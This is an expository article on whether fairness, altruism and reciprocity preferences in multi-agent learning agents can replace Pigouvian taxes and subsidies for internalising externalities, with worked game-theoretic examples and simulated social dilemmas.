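# Fairness, altruism and reciprocity in learning agents as a substitute for paying them to account for social cost

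## Social cost, payments and preferences about others

An externality is an effect of one agent's action on others that the agent's own reward does not reflect. A factory's smoke imposes a negative externality on its neighbours, and a person who takes a vaccine confers a positive one on everybody she might have infected. The social cost of an action is its full cost, to the agent and to everyone else. Economists have mostly tried to make agents account for their effects on others through payments, such as taxes on harm and subsidies for benefits. But people often avoid harming others even when nobody charges them for it, because they care how others fare, dislike unfair outcomes or want to return a kindness. A designer can build these concerns directly into an artificial agent's objective. Economists and computer scientists have both studied how far such concerns can replace payments.

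The economist Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* that industrialists consider the private net product of their operations, which is what they themselves gain, and not the social net product, which includes the effects on everyone. Self-interest moves resources to the uses that pay their owners best, which also serves society only where the private and social products are the same. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Pigou did not call the gap between the two an "externality", although his examples of it included factory smoke and the spread of knowledge.

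A Pigouvian tax is a charge on an action equal to the harm it does to others. If the action benefits others, the tax becomes a subsidy. Suppose a batch of goods earns a firm 10 and does 14 of damage downstream. The firm makes the batch if it is untaxed, but stops if it has to pay 14. A firm that earns 20 from the same batch pays the 14 and continues, as it should, because the batch is worth more than the damage it does. Economists use the term internalisation for changing an agent's incentives so that it takes its externality into account.

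A learning agent here is a program that adjusts a policy to raise the reward it receives. The policy assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent observes. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), each agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and shifts its policy towards actions that raised its expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. If its action reduces another agent's reward by 50, that loss does not affect its own reward. *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) therefore applies the economic definition to learners almost word for word, replacing market transactions with the agent's individual reward.

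### A dilemma with numbers

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest case in which this goes wrong. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The table gives one player's payoff, and its last row subtracts a Pigouvian tax.

| Own choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
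|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |
| Defect, after the tax | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 − 4 = −3 |

Without the tax, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players end with 1 each when they could have had 3. The tax equals the loss that defecting causes the other player. A cooperator gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3, and a defector gets 1 instead of 5, a loss of 4. With this tax, cooperation is dominant, meaning that it gives a higher payoff against either choice.

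Both players then cooperate, so the tax raises no money. Any flat charge above 2 would also work, since neither player gains more than 2 by defecting. But a planner must know the defector's gain to set the lowest charge that works, and needs to know only the harm to set the Pigouvian charge. A subsidy for cooperating, equal to the benefit to the other player, gives the same incentive but costs whoever funds it 6 in every round when both cooperate.

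The harm to others is easy to confuse with the net loss to the group. Hua and colleagues measure an agent's externality as the fall in total reward when that agent alone departs from the best joint plan. Here the defector gains 2 and the other player loses 3, so the total falls from 6 to 5 and the externality is 1. After a charge of 1, defecting against a cooperator would still yield 4, compared with 3 for cooperating. The tax does make cooperation dominant in a Prisoner's Dilemma in their paper, but a charge equal to the group's net loss can do that only if the victim loses more than twice what the defector gains.

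Without the tax, a player who values the other's payoff exactly as much as his own (an altruism weight *w* of 1) also prefers to cooperate. Against a cooperator, defecting is worth 5 + 0 = 5 to him and cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6. Against a defector, defecting is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and cooperating is worth 0 + 5 = 5. Cooperating is better by 1 in the first case and by 3 in the second, the same margins as under the tax.

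### What separates a payment from a preference

A tax and a social preference can present a learner with the same problem, because each reaches the learning algorithm as a number added to the environment's reward, and the algorithm works the same way wherever that number comes from. The differences between the two lie outside the agent.

Someone other than the agent's owner sets a payment. In Hua and colleagues' system, a central planner sets the payments, and this planner is also a learner that tries to raise the total reward. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), the agents pay one another, and each learns which of the others' actions to reward, at a cost to itself. A social preference instead comes from the agent's own designer, usually as an intrinsic reward, which is added to the reward from the environment.

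Payments and social preferences also require different observations. Hua's planner sees the full state of the game and every agent's action. The inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues, which dislike gaps between their own rewards and those of others, see a running total of each player's rewards at every step. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) object in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that such a signal is available in a simulator but rarely outside one; rival carmakers, for instance, have no reason to make their cars report their objectives to each other. Their own agents see only what the others observe and do. Each agent fits a model of its own reward and uses it to estimate what it would have earned in another agent's place. This estimate matches the other agent's reward only if both value the same things.

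In the model of *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026), the planner observes how much harm a product does, while a conscientious buyer may have only a signal of it. These buyers judge a purchase by how they themselves would fare if others bought in the same way, so they ignore harm that never reaches them, but a tax can still cover that harm.

A payment moves resources from one party to another. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, adds a transfer to the agent's reward and subtracts it from the reward of the principal, the party that pays, so it cancels out of their joint total. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) also keeps all payments among the players, whereas a Pigouvian tax may send money out of the group. An intrinsic reward transfers nothing between agents. If an agent loses 4 points to "guilt", no other agent gains those points, so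 the agent it wronged is not compensated.

An owner can delete a social preference from its agent's objective, but it cannot delete a tax that somebody else levies. In the dilemma above, the owner has a reason to delete the preference, because a selfish agent earns 5 instead of 3 against a partner that still cooperates. Yang and colleagues decided against training all agents on one global reward partly because self-interested parties may not adopt it, and that doubt applies equally to altruism that an owner would have to install voluntarily. In their scheme, an agent cannot refuse an incentive it is given, though they expect that a more capable agent might.

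### Three simulated games

A single choice between two options leaves out most of what learning involves. Much of the simulation evidence comes instead from sequential social dilemmas, which play out over many steps and in which agents must learn a course of behaviour to cooperate. Hughes and colleagues define these as games where mutual cooperation gives each agent a higher reward than mutual defection, and a higher reward than cooperating alone among defectors. Agents must also have at least one of two temptations to defect. The first is greed, where defecting among cooperators gives a higher reward than cooperating with them, and the second is fear, where cooperating among defectors gives a lower reward than defecting too. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, since defecting gives 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector.

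Yang and colleagues devised Escape Room, the simplest of the three games. Agents start in a room with a lever and a door. The door opens only while a set number of them hold the lever, and an agent that goes through the open door earns 10. An agent loses 1 for pulling the lever or making a move that achieves nothing. The best total is 10 − 1 = 9 with two agents and one needed at the lever, and 10 − 2 = 8 with three agents and two needed. Mohamed and colleagues use a milder version that penalizes only pulling the lever and requires half the agents, rounded up, to pull it. Five agents can then reach a total of 17. A selfish learner has no reason to pull the lever in either version, because the 10 always goes to another agent.

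Cleanup, from Hughes and colleagues, is a public goods problem on a grid, with five agents in the original version. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. Apples grow in an orchard, more slowly as waste builds up in a river elsewhere on the map, and stop growing when the waste passes a certain level. Every episode begins past that level, so no agent can collect apples until one cleans the river, which earns no reward. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, point out that the cleaning beam has a short range. An agent must therefore leave the orchard to clean, and the agents that stay there get the apples that grow as a result.

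In Harvest, from the same paper by Hughes and colleagues, agents need to show restraint. Each apple again gives a reward of 1, but apples regrow only near other apples. An empty spot with three or more apples within two squares refills with probability 0.05 at each step, or about once in 20 steps. With one apple nearby, the probability is 0.005, or about once in 200 steps of a 1,000-step episode. With none, it is zero, so an agent that eats the last apple in a patch gains 1 but ends regrowth there for everyone.

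In both of these games, an agent can also fire a fining beam. Each hit lowers the reward of the agent that fired it by 1 and the target's reward by 50. Nobody receives the 50, so the fine is a punishment and not a transfer. The group's total reward falls by 51 with each hit, the same as losing 51 apples.

Hughes and colleagues checked that the two grid games were social dilemmas by altering the environment to force some agents to cooperate or defect. In Harvest they barred some agents from picking apples in sparse areas, and in Cleanup they took away some agents' ability to clean. The resulting payoffs met the definition. Later papers change the maps and the number of agents, so raw apple counts from different papers are rarely comparable.

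### Measuring the outcome

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that with several agents, ranking outcomes by total return can give a different order from ranking them by the worst-off agent's share, whereas with one agent there is only a single return to raise.

Collective return is the sum of all agents' environment rewards over an episode. It excludes intrinsic rewards, so a designer cannot inflate it simply by giving larger bonuses for good behaviour. Hughes and colleagues give the measure divided by episode length, which changes its scale but not the ranking of results when episodes are equally long.

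Their measure of equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. With *N* agents and returns *R*, it is

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ).

E is 1 when all agents have equal returns and 0.2 when one agent of five takes everything. The formula assumes a positive total and is unreliable when fines or lever costs push returns below zero. It also doesn't measure how large the returns are, so five agents with one apple each have the same E as five with three hundred each.

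Nash welfare combines size and balance. For two players, *GT-HarmBench* (2026) multiplies each player's gain over the lowest payoff that he could have received in the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above this gives 9 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 when one player exploits the other, although exploitation has the second-highest total. For larger groups Mohamed and colleagues take a geometric mean:

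NW = exp[(1/N) Σᵢ ln(1 + max(Rᵢ + c, 0))] − 1,

where the shift *c* is 5 in Escape Room, to accommodate negative returns, and 0 elsewhere.

The choice made a large difference in their Cleanup results. Five purely benevolent agents that could read one another's true rewards gathered 1,530 apples, about 300 each on average, but the poorest got none, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Their Nash welfare was 70. A group of inequity-averse agents that estimated one another's rewards gathered about 12% fewer apples but shared the cleaning and the apples almost evenly, and their Nash welfare was 270.

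### Five tests for a replacement

If agents with a preference about others cooperate more than selfish learners, that is weak evidence that the preference can replace a payment, because almost any sensible intervention beats selfish learners in these games. To pass the stricter test of efficiency, the preference should raise the collective return about as high as a payment does in the same game, and close to the best attainable return where that is known.

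The division of gains needs to be tested separately from the total. In two-agent Escape Room, the efficient outcome leaves one agent with 10 and the other with −1. If the agent that leaves pays 2 to the one at the lever, they end with 8 and 1. An altruist pulls the lever without payment and stays at −1, but the total is 9 in both cases. A similar split can occur in Cleanup. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports that, under one training method, one of four agents monopolised the apples while another mostly cleaned.

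One way to compare payments with preferences about others is to ask what information each requires and whether anyone could obtain it outside a simulator. A preference that works only if an agent has access to other agents' true rewards removes the need for a planner, but assuming that access may be just as demanding.

The main doubt about relying on preferences is whether they are robust to selfish agents. A tax affects every agent it covers, including selfish ones. But when an altruist meets a selfish player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the altruist gets 0 and the selfish player gets 5, which gives the selfish player no reason to change. Hughes and colleagues concede that their agents that are averse to being ahead are "quite exploitable" and sustain cooperation only if nearly the whole population shares the aversion.

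The last test is whether a preference lasts when owners can retrain their agents and when agents that lack it compete with those that have it. Where preferences and payments operate side by side, the preference may also have to withstand the payments, because a fine or a fee can cause crowding out, a fall in the cooperation that people had offered freely. Payments are not permanent either, since a tax lasts only as long as some authority can measure the harm and collect the charge. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* notes that corrective taxes also have limits of implementation and scope. To judge a preference fairly, we should therefore compare it with a payment that somebody could actually run, which is often much cruder than the exact 3 or 4 of the worked example.

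## The main models of fairness, altruism and reciprocity

A designer who wants to give an agent a preference about others needs a formula for it. Economists developed the main formulas between 1993 and 2006 to explain why people in laboratory games give money away, turn down unfair offers and pay to punish free riders. Some depend only on the players' final payoffs. Others also depend on what the players believed and intended, which makes them much harder to program. In the formulas below, *xᵢ* is player *i*'s own payoff, *Uᵢ* is what player *i* tries to maximise, and *n* is the number of players.

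### Altruism as a weight or an angle

The simplest model adds a fraction of everyone else's payoff to the player's own:

Uᵢ = xᵢ + w Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ.

Let *w* be the weight a player puts on another player's payoff, relative to her own. A selfish player has *w* = 0, and a spiteful one has a negative *w*. The model reflects the observation that people give money to strangers who can't repay them. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) cites an experiment in which only about 20% of dictators kept everything and about 60% gave something, but less than half. A constant *w* can't explain these partial gifts, because a dictator with *w* below 1 should keep the whole sum and one with *w* above 1 should give it all away.

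Psychologists often express the same trade-off as an angle θ, the social value orientation:

Uᵢ = xᵢ cos θ + xⱼ sin θ.

Dividing by cos θ gives the altruism formula with *w* = tan θ. A player at 0° is selfish, one at 45° weighs both payoffs equally, and one at 90° cares only about the other player. The angle comes from experiments in which people chose between pairs of payoffs for themselves and a stranger. Some people consistently chose the larger total, others chose the larger payoff for themselves, and a few chose the largest lead over the stranger, which corresponds to a negative angle.

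In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Against a cooperator, an altruist values cooperating at 3 + 3*w* and defecting at 5, so he cooperates if *w* is at least 2/3. Against a defector, he values cooperating at 5*w* and defecting at 1 + *w*, so he cooperates if *w* is at least 1/4. Cooperation is therefore dominant above *w* = 2/3, which corresponds to an angle of about 34 degrees.

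A moderately altruistic player, with *w* between 1/4 and 2/3, defects against a cooperator but cooperates with a defector. Two such players therefore have an equilibrium in which one exploits the other, defecting while the other cooperates, and neither would gain by changing only its own choice.

### Inequity aversion

Altruism can't explain why people refuse money in the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share of a sum to a responder, who can accept it or reject it and leave both with nothing. Selfish and altruistic responders should both accept any positive offer. But in the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, responders often rejected low offers, and about 70% of proposers offered between 40% and 50% of the sum. In a market experiment, by contrast, nine proposers competed to have one responder accept their offer, and in all four countries where it took place, the responder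 was getting the whole sum after five or six rounds.

Fehr and Schmidt set out to explain both results with one formula:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [α/(n − 1)] Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [β/(n − 1)] Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

The α term is the utility a player loses from having less than others, and the β term is the utility he loses from having more. Each player compares himself with everyone else in the group but ignores inequality among the others. Dividing by *n* − 1 keeps the strength of the aversion the same in groups of different sizes.

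With two players, the parameters can be interpreted in terms of money. A player with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With β = 1, he would throw a dollar away just to reduce his lead. Fehr and Schmidt consider that implausible and require β to be below 1. They also assume that β is at least 0, although they believe that some people enjoy being ahead. They put no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 would pay a dollar to reduce the payoff of someone ahead of him by $1.25. Finally, they require α to be at least as large as β, because the evidence suggests that people mind being behind more than being ahead.

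In the ultimatum game, a responder who accepts a share *s* below one half gets utility *s* − α(1 − 2*s*), so he rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α). With α = 1, he rejects anything under a third. In the market game, no single bidder can prevent inequality, because a rival will win if he doesn't. But he can get ahead of his rivals by bidding more, so even a very inequity-averse bidder acts as if he were selfish.

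In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an inequity-averse player gets 3 from cooperating with a cooperator. Defecting would give him 5 but put him 5 ahead, so it is worth 5 − 5β to him. He therefore cooperates if β is at least 0.4, and if both players meet this condition, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because cooperating with a defector is worth −5α and defecting is worth 1, whatever the player's β.

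Which equilibrium two such players reach depends on how much they trust each other. If a player thinks that the other will cooperate with probability *p*, he cooperates when

p(5β − 2) ≥ (1 − p)(1 + 5α).

With α = β = 0.6, a player has to be at least 80% sure that the other player will cooperate before he cooperates himself, and about 86% sure if α rises to 1. Aversion to being behind makes cooperation more fragile here because it leaves him worse off when he cooperates and the other player defects.

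Much of this difficulty disappears if the players move one after the other. A second mover with β above 0.4 copies the first mover's choice. The first mover then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so even a selfish first mover cooperates if he knows that the second mover will copy him.

### Shares, totals and the worst-off

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels (2000) started from much the same bargaining evidence, but their players care about their share of the group's total payoff. For a given payoff, a player is happiest when his share *sᵢ* is exactly 1/*n*. A simple version for two players is

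Uᵢ = xᵢ − (b/2)(sᵢ − 1/2)²,

where *b* is the weight on getting an equal share. A lone defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma takes the whole total of 5, which costs him *b*/8, so he prefers mutual cooperation if *b* is at least 16.

This model needs less information than Fehr and Schmidt's, because a player has to know only the group's total, not who earned what. The drawback, as Fehr and Schmidt point out, is that a cooperator who falls below the group average because of one free rider can improve his relative position equally well by punishing the free rider or a fellow cooperator. The model also implies that small departures from equality barely reduce a player's utility. A player who can choose how much to give would therefore always hold a little back, and cooperation would then break down.

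Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, questioned whether people dislike inequality as such. Many of their participants chose to raise the total payoff or help the worst-off player even when this made the outcome less equal. The two economists proposed the formula

Uᵢ = (1 − λ)xᵢ + λ[δ min(x₁, …, xₙ) + (1 − δ) Σⱼ xⱼ].

Here λ is the weight on the group's welfare relative to the player's own payoff, and δ divides that weight between the group's lowest payoff and its total payoff. With δ = 0, the formula reduces to altruism with *w* = λ. With δ = 1 and two players, it becomes inequity aversion with β = λ and no envy (α = 0). In a fuller version, players also stop caring about someone who has behaved badly.

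The table shows when a player cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma under each model.

| Model | Cooperates with a cooperator if | Cooperates with a defector if |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | w ≥ 2/3 | w ≥ 1/4 |
| Inequity aversion | β ≥ 0.4 | never |
| Bolton and Ockenfels, two-player version | b ≥ 16 | never |
| Charness and Rabin, δ = 1/2 | λ ≥ 1/2 | λ ≥ 1/2 |

The thresholds of 2/3 and 0.4 in the middle column are the same condition. A player who is ahead gives weight 1 − β to his own payoff and β to the other player's, so at β = 0.4 the other's payoff counts 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, as much as his own. Altruism and inequity aversion differ only when a player is behind, because the altruist still wants to raise the other's payoff while the inequity-averse player wants to lower it.

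### Kindness and beliefs

In all of these formulas except Charness and Rabin's fuller version, a player reacts to an unequal outcome in the same way however it came about. But how an outcome came about does affect people's reactions. Fehr and Schmidt describe an ultimatum experiment by Sally Blount in which responders accepted lower offers when a random device had set them than when the proposer had chosen them.

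Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, pioneered the models that take account of intentions. He wanted to capture three observations: people make sacrifices to help those who are kind to them, they make sacrifices to hurt those who are unkind, and they do both less readily as the cost rises. *Modelling Kindness* (2018) summarises his measure of kindness as the payoff that a player believes he is giving the other, minus an "equitable payoff" halfway between the most and the least that he could have given. Rabin takes the lower end of this range only from efficient outcomes, those where neither player could gain without the other losing. He then divides by the difference between the best and worst payoffs that the player could have given:

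fᵢ = (payoff given to j − equitable payoff) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff).

This number lies between −1 and 1/2. Each player then maximises

Uᵢ = xᵢ + f̃ⱼ(1 + fᵢ),

where *f̃ⱼ* is how kind player *i* believes *j* is being to him. If *f̃ⱼ* is positive, he gains by being kind in return, and if it is negative, he gains by being unkind.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player facing a cooperator can give her 3 or 0. The equitable payoff is 1.5, so cooperating has a kindness of (3 − 1.5)/3 = 1/2 and defecting has −1/2. Against a defector, he can give 5 or 1, and the kindness values are the same. If both cooperate, each has a utility of 3 + ½ × 1½ = 3.75. If one defects instead, his utility is 5 + ½ × ½ = 5.25, so mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium.

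Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium if all payoffs shrink to a quarter or less. The gain from defecting is then at most 0.5, while returning the other player's kindness is worth 0.5 at any scale. A designer could get the same effect by multiplying the kindness term by four. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every scale, because defecting serves both a player's self-interest and his wish to retaliate. *Fairness in Repeated Games* applies a version of the model to long games with small stakes in each round, and shows that players can cooperate in every round of a finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma even if the stakes add up to a large sum.

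If the other player has no option but to cooperate, Rabin's player defects, because he has no reason to reciprocate cooperation that wasn't a choice. An altruist with *w* above 2/3 would still cooperate, and so would an inequity-averse player with β above 0.4.

A designer can write the kindness bonuses into the payoff table of the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, because cooperating is kind and defecting is unkind whatever anyone expects. Rabin uses another game, the Battle of the Sexes, to show why this fails in general. Two people each choose between the opera and the boxing. They gain only if they go to the same event, but he prefers the opera and she prefers the boxing. Suppose he thinks she will go to the boxing. If he also thinks she expects to meet him there, he joins her. But if he thinks she expects him to be at the opera, he concludes that she is giving up her own payoff to spite him.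 If the stakes are small enough, he goes to the opera to spite her back. Her action and the material payoffs are the same in both cases, so no fixed table of payoffs for actions can produce both of his choices.

Rabin's model also predicts poorly when one player moves first. Suppose the second mover in the Prisoner's Dilemma will copy whatever the first mover does. The first mover is then choosing between a payoff of 3 each and a payoff of 1 each. Only 3 each is efficient, so the equitable payoff is 3. Cooperating counts as zero kindness because it gives the second mover exactly that amount, so the second mover has no kindness to return and defects. Fehr and Schmidt note that in experiments second movers commonly return cooperation.

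Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, extended Rabin's approach to games with successive moves, in which players update their beliefs as the game goes on. For two players, their formula is

Uᵢ = xᵢ + Y κᵢ κ̃ⱼ,

where *Y* is the strength of the wish to reciprocate, κᵢ is *i*'s kindness to *j* in units of payoff, and κ̃ⱼ is the kindness that *i* believes he is receiving. They judge whether a strategy is efficient against everything the other player might do, so the first mover's option to defect stays in the comparison. If the second mover will copy her, she gives him 3 by cooperating when she could have given him 1, which is a kindness of 1. His reply decides whether she gets 3 or 0. Returning her kindness is therefore worth 3*Y* to him, enough to outweigh the 2 he would gain by defecting if *Y* is at least 2/3.

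But if he thinks that she cooperated while expecting him to defect, then she meant to give him 5 instead of 1, and her kindness was 2. Returning it is now worth 6*Y*, so a *Y* of 1/3 is enough for him to cooperate. A second mover with *Y* = 0.5 therefore wants to do the opposite of what he thinks she expected. The only consistent outcome is that he chooses at random, cooperating two-thirds of the time.

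Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, surveyed people about what they consider kind and concluded that both outcomes and intentions count. Their model adds, at each point where player *i* decides,

ρ × ϑ(xᵢ − xⱼ) × (change in j's payoff caused by i's response),

where the payoffs are the ones he expects at that point, and ρ is his concern for reciprocity. The factor ϑ is 1 if *j* acted deliberately and smaller if she had no real alternative. A ϑ above zero for unintended outcomes allows a responder to reject even a randomly generated offer. In the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, the second mover in this model never cooperates with certainty, because the two players would then expect equal payoffs and he would have no kindness to return. With ρ = 1, he cooperates about 87% of the time.

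Researchers still use these models. *Pay It Forward* (Chuan and Zhang, 2025) combines altruism, inequity aversion and indirect reciprocity in a single model based on beliefs. In indirect reciprocity, people pass a kindness on to somebody else.

The models differ in how hard they are to use in a learning agent because their formulas need different inputs. An inequity-averse learner needs only the players' rewards. A learner based on Rabin's model also needs the best and worst outcomes its partner could have given it, which themselves have to be learned in a game with many steps, and an estimate of what the partner expected it to do. These estimates change during training, so the same action with the same result can earn a different intrinsic reward at different points in training.

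### A public good with one selfish member

The models that need only payoffs differ more in larger groups. Suppose four players each have 10 tokens and decide how many to give to a common pool. Each token given returns 0.4 to every player, including the giver, so the giver loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 in total. Each player ends up with 10 if nobody gives and 16 if everybody gives everything. A Pigouvian subsidy would pay 1.2 per token, although anything above 0.6 would persuade a selfish player to give.

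An altruist values the others' gain at 1.2*w*, so he gives if *w* is at least 0.5, regardless of what they do. In a group of ten, with the same return per token, a *w* of 1/6 would be enough because each token helps more people. Under social value orientation, a *w* of 0.5 is an angle of about 27 degrees if the designer sums the others' payoffs, but the required angle rises to about 56 degrees if the designer averages them.

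Inequity aversion also averages the payoff gaps between a player and the others. Suppose the other three players give everything. If the fourth keeps a token, he gains 0.6 and moves ahead of all three by 1, which lowers his utility by β. He therefore gives if β is at least 0.6, whatever the size of the group.

Now suppose that one of the others is selfish and gives nothing. An inequity-averse player who gives everything is 10 behind the selfish player and level with the other two. If he keeps one token, three things change:

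- his own payoff rises by 0.6;
- he is 1 less behind the selfish player, which is worth α/3;
- he moves ahead of the two remaining givers by 1, which costs him 2β/3.

He gives the token only if 2β/3 is at least 0.6 + α/3, or

β ≥ 0.9 + α/2.

Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions rule this out. They require α to be at least as large as β, so the condition could hold only if β were at least 1.8, but they also require β to be less than 1. The two other givers therefore stop as well, and in the only equilibrium nobody gives anything. Even without the restriction on α, only someone who hated being ahead and hardly minded being behind would go on giving.

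Fehr and Schmidt prove a general version of this result. Let *a* be the return per token to each player, and let *k* be the number of players with *a* + β below 1, who never give. If *k*/(*n* − 1) is greater than *a*/2, nobody gives in equilibrium. If *k* is smaller, the rest can keep giving provided that each of them satisfies

k/(n − 1) < (a + β − 1)/(α + β).

With *a* = 0.4, a group needs at least seven members to tolerate a single free rider, and in a group of seven, every other member needs a β above 0.9.

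Altruists are far less sensitive to a selfish member. If three players with *w* above 0.5 share a group with one selfish player, they keep giving and get 12 each, while he gets 22. The group's total is 58, compared with 64 if everybody gives and 40 if nobody does. One selfish member therefore lowers the total by 6 in a group of altruists and by 24 in a group of inequity-averse players, because the altruists keep giving even when they are exploited.

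### Costly punishment

Punishment can restore cooperation among inequity-averse players. Fehr and Schmidt wanted to explain an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter with the same group size and the same return of 0.4. Most participants gave little or nothing in the final round of the ordinary game, but when the same people could pay to reduce one another's earnings, about 80% gave everything.

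In the model's second stage, after the giving, each player sees what the others gave and can pay *c*, which is less than 1, to reduce any other player's payoff by 1. Selfish players never punish, because it costs them money and brings them nothing. Altruists don't either, because punishing hurts both players. But an inequity-averse player who is behind a free rider can narrow the gap by punishing, because the free rider loses 1 and the punisher loses only *c*.

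Fehr and Schmidt suppose that *n*′ of the players are "conditionally cooperative enforcers" and that the rest are entirely selfish. Full giving by everyone is an equilibrium if each enforcer has *a* + β of at least 1 and

c < α / [(n − 1)(1 + α) − (n′ − 1)(α + β)].

The first condition ensures that an enforcer is willing to give when everyone else does. The second ensures that he would pay to punish someone who has defected, which makes his threat credible. With *n* = 4, *a* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.2, a single enforcer is enough if his β is at least 0.6 and his α is above 1.5. With two enforcers whose β is 0.6, each needs an α above only 0.8.

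Suppose that three players give all their tokens and a selfish player keeps his. Before any punishment, he has 22 and the others have 12 each. The only enforcer among the three then spends 2.5 to take 12.5 from him, which leaves the enforcer and the selfish player with 9.5 each. The selfish player would have had 16 if he had given his tokens too, so he gives them if he expects to be punished.

If the enforcer punished less, he would save money and fall less far behind the two givers who don't punish, but he would be behind the free rider. When α is above 1.5, his dislike of being behind the free rider outweighs those two gains. A strong aversion to being behind therefore makes the threat to punish believable, even though it helps to destroy cooperation when nobody can punish.

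The punishment is 1.25 for each token withheld, which is close to the Pigouvian charge of 1.2 only by coincidence. The enforcer is trying to equalise his payoff with the free rider's, and he doesn't need to know how much harm the free rider did to the group. Like the fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest, his punishment transfers nothing to the victims. Carrying it out reduces the group's payoff by 15, but nothing is lost as long as everyone believes the threat.

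The result also depends on what the players know and expect. A selfish player gives only if he believes that an enforcer is present, and the game still has an equilibrium in which nobody gives. Fehr and Schmidt argue that players would settle on full giving because it is the only outcome that is both efficient and equal. They calculate that about 61% of randomly formed groups of four would contain the necessary enforcers, but they assumed the distribution of α and β, including a perfect correlation between the two.

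## What theory says about replacing payments with preferences

An agent with an altruism weight *w* of 1 counts every other agent's reward as fully as its own, so it maximises the group's total reward, *W*:

Uᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ = W.

If all agents have this weight, they share one objective, *W*. No agent can raise *W* by departing alone from a joint plan that maximizes it, so the social optimum is an equilibrium. The argument also applies to policies in a long game, with the collective return as *W*.

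A Pigouvian tax leads to the same choices. Let *B* be the total that the other agents would get if agent *i* took some harmless baseline action. The tax equals the amount by which *i*'s actual choice reduces that total, so its reward after tax is

xᵢ − (B − Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ) = W − B.

Agent *i* can't influence *B*, so it ranks its options as a full altruist does. That is why the altruist and the taxed player in the Prisoner's Dilemma had the same margins of 1 and 3 in favour of cooperating.

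The equivalence doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because a worse equilibrium can exist alongside the best one. In Escape Room with three agents, where the door needs two of them at the lever, an agent that pulls alone loses 1 and opens nothing. If the other two stay where they are, even a full altruist stays put, and the total is 0 instead of 8. A subsidy equal to the benefit to others also fails, because a lone pull benefits nobody. A planner can remove the bad equilibrium, which no value of *w* can do, with a cruder subsidy of 2 for every pull, whatever the others do. Pulling then beats staying put, and once two agents hold the lever, the third prefers to leave, so the planner pays out 4.

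### The tax on a partial altruist

An agent with *w* below 1 takes account of only part of the harm it does, so a tax has to cover the rest. Suppose an action gains the agent *g*, does harm *h* to others and attracts a charge *t*. The agent acts if *g* is greater than *t* + *wh*, and for the group's sake it should act only if *g* is greater than *h*. The right charge is therefore

t = (1 − w)h.

This residual tax is the full Pigouvian tax for a selfish agent and zero for a full altruist.

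A planner who charges an altruist the full tax overcorrects. The firm in the earlier example earns 20 from a batch of goods that does 14 of damage. If its owner has a *w* of 0.5, she already counts 7 of the damage. A residual tax of 7 brings the total she weighs to 14, and she produces the batch. Under the full tax of 14, she acts as if the batch cost 21 and cancels it, which loses the group 6.

The same formula applies to subsidies. In the four-player public-good game, the full subsidy of 1.2 per token falls to 0.6 for players with a *w* of 0.5. Without any subsidy, these players are already indifferent between giving and keeping a token, so the remaining 0.6 matters only if some of them have better uses for their tokens. A player who can earn 1.5 by keeping a token loses 1.1 by giving it, since 0.4 comes back to her. The group still gains from the gift, but she makes it only with the 0.6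 subsidy. If she could earn 1.8 by keeping the token, she would lose 1.4 by giving it and should keep it, but with the full subsidy she would give it away.

All this assumes that the altruist ignores where the money goes. If the charge goes to the people she harms and she counts it as a benefit to them, she treats paying *t* as a loss of only (1 − *w*)*t*. She then acts if *g* exceeds *wh* + (1 − *w*)*t*, so the correct charge is the full *h*, whatever her *w*. A designer who adds both altruism and payments to a learning agent therefore has to decide whether the altruism term uses the other agents' rewards before or after payments. The residual tax is correct if the term uses rewards before payments and no further concern for the recipients enters the objective, while the full tax is correct if it uses rewards after payments.

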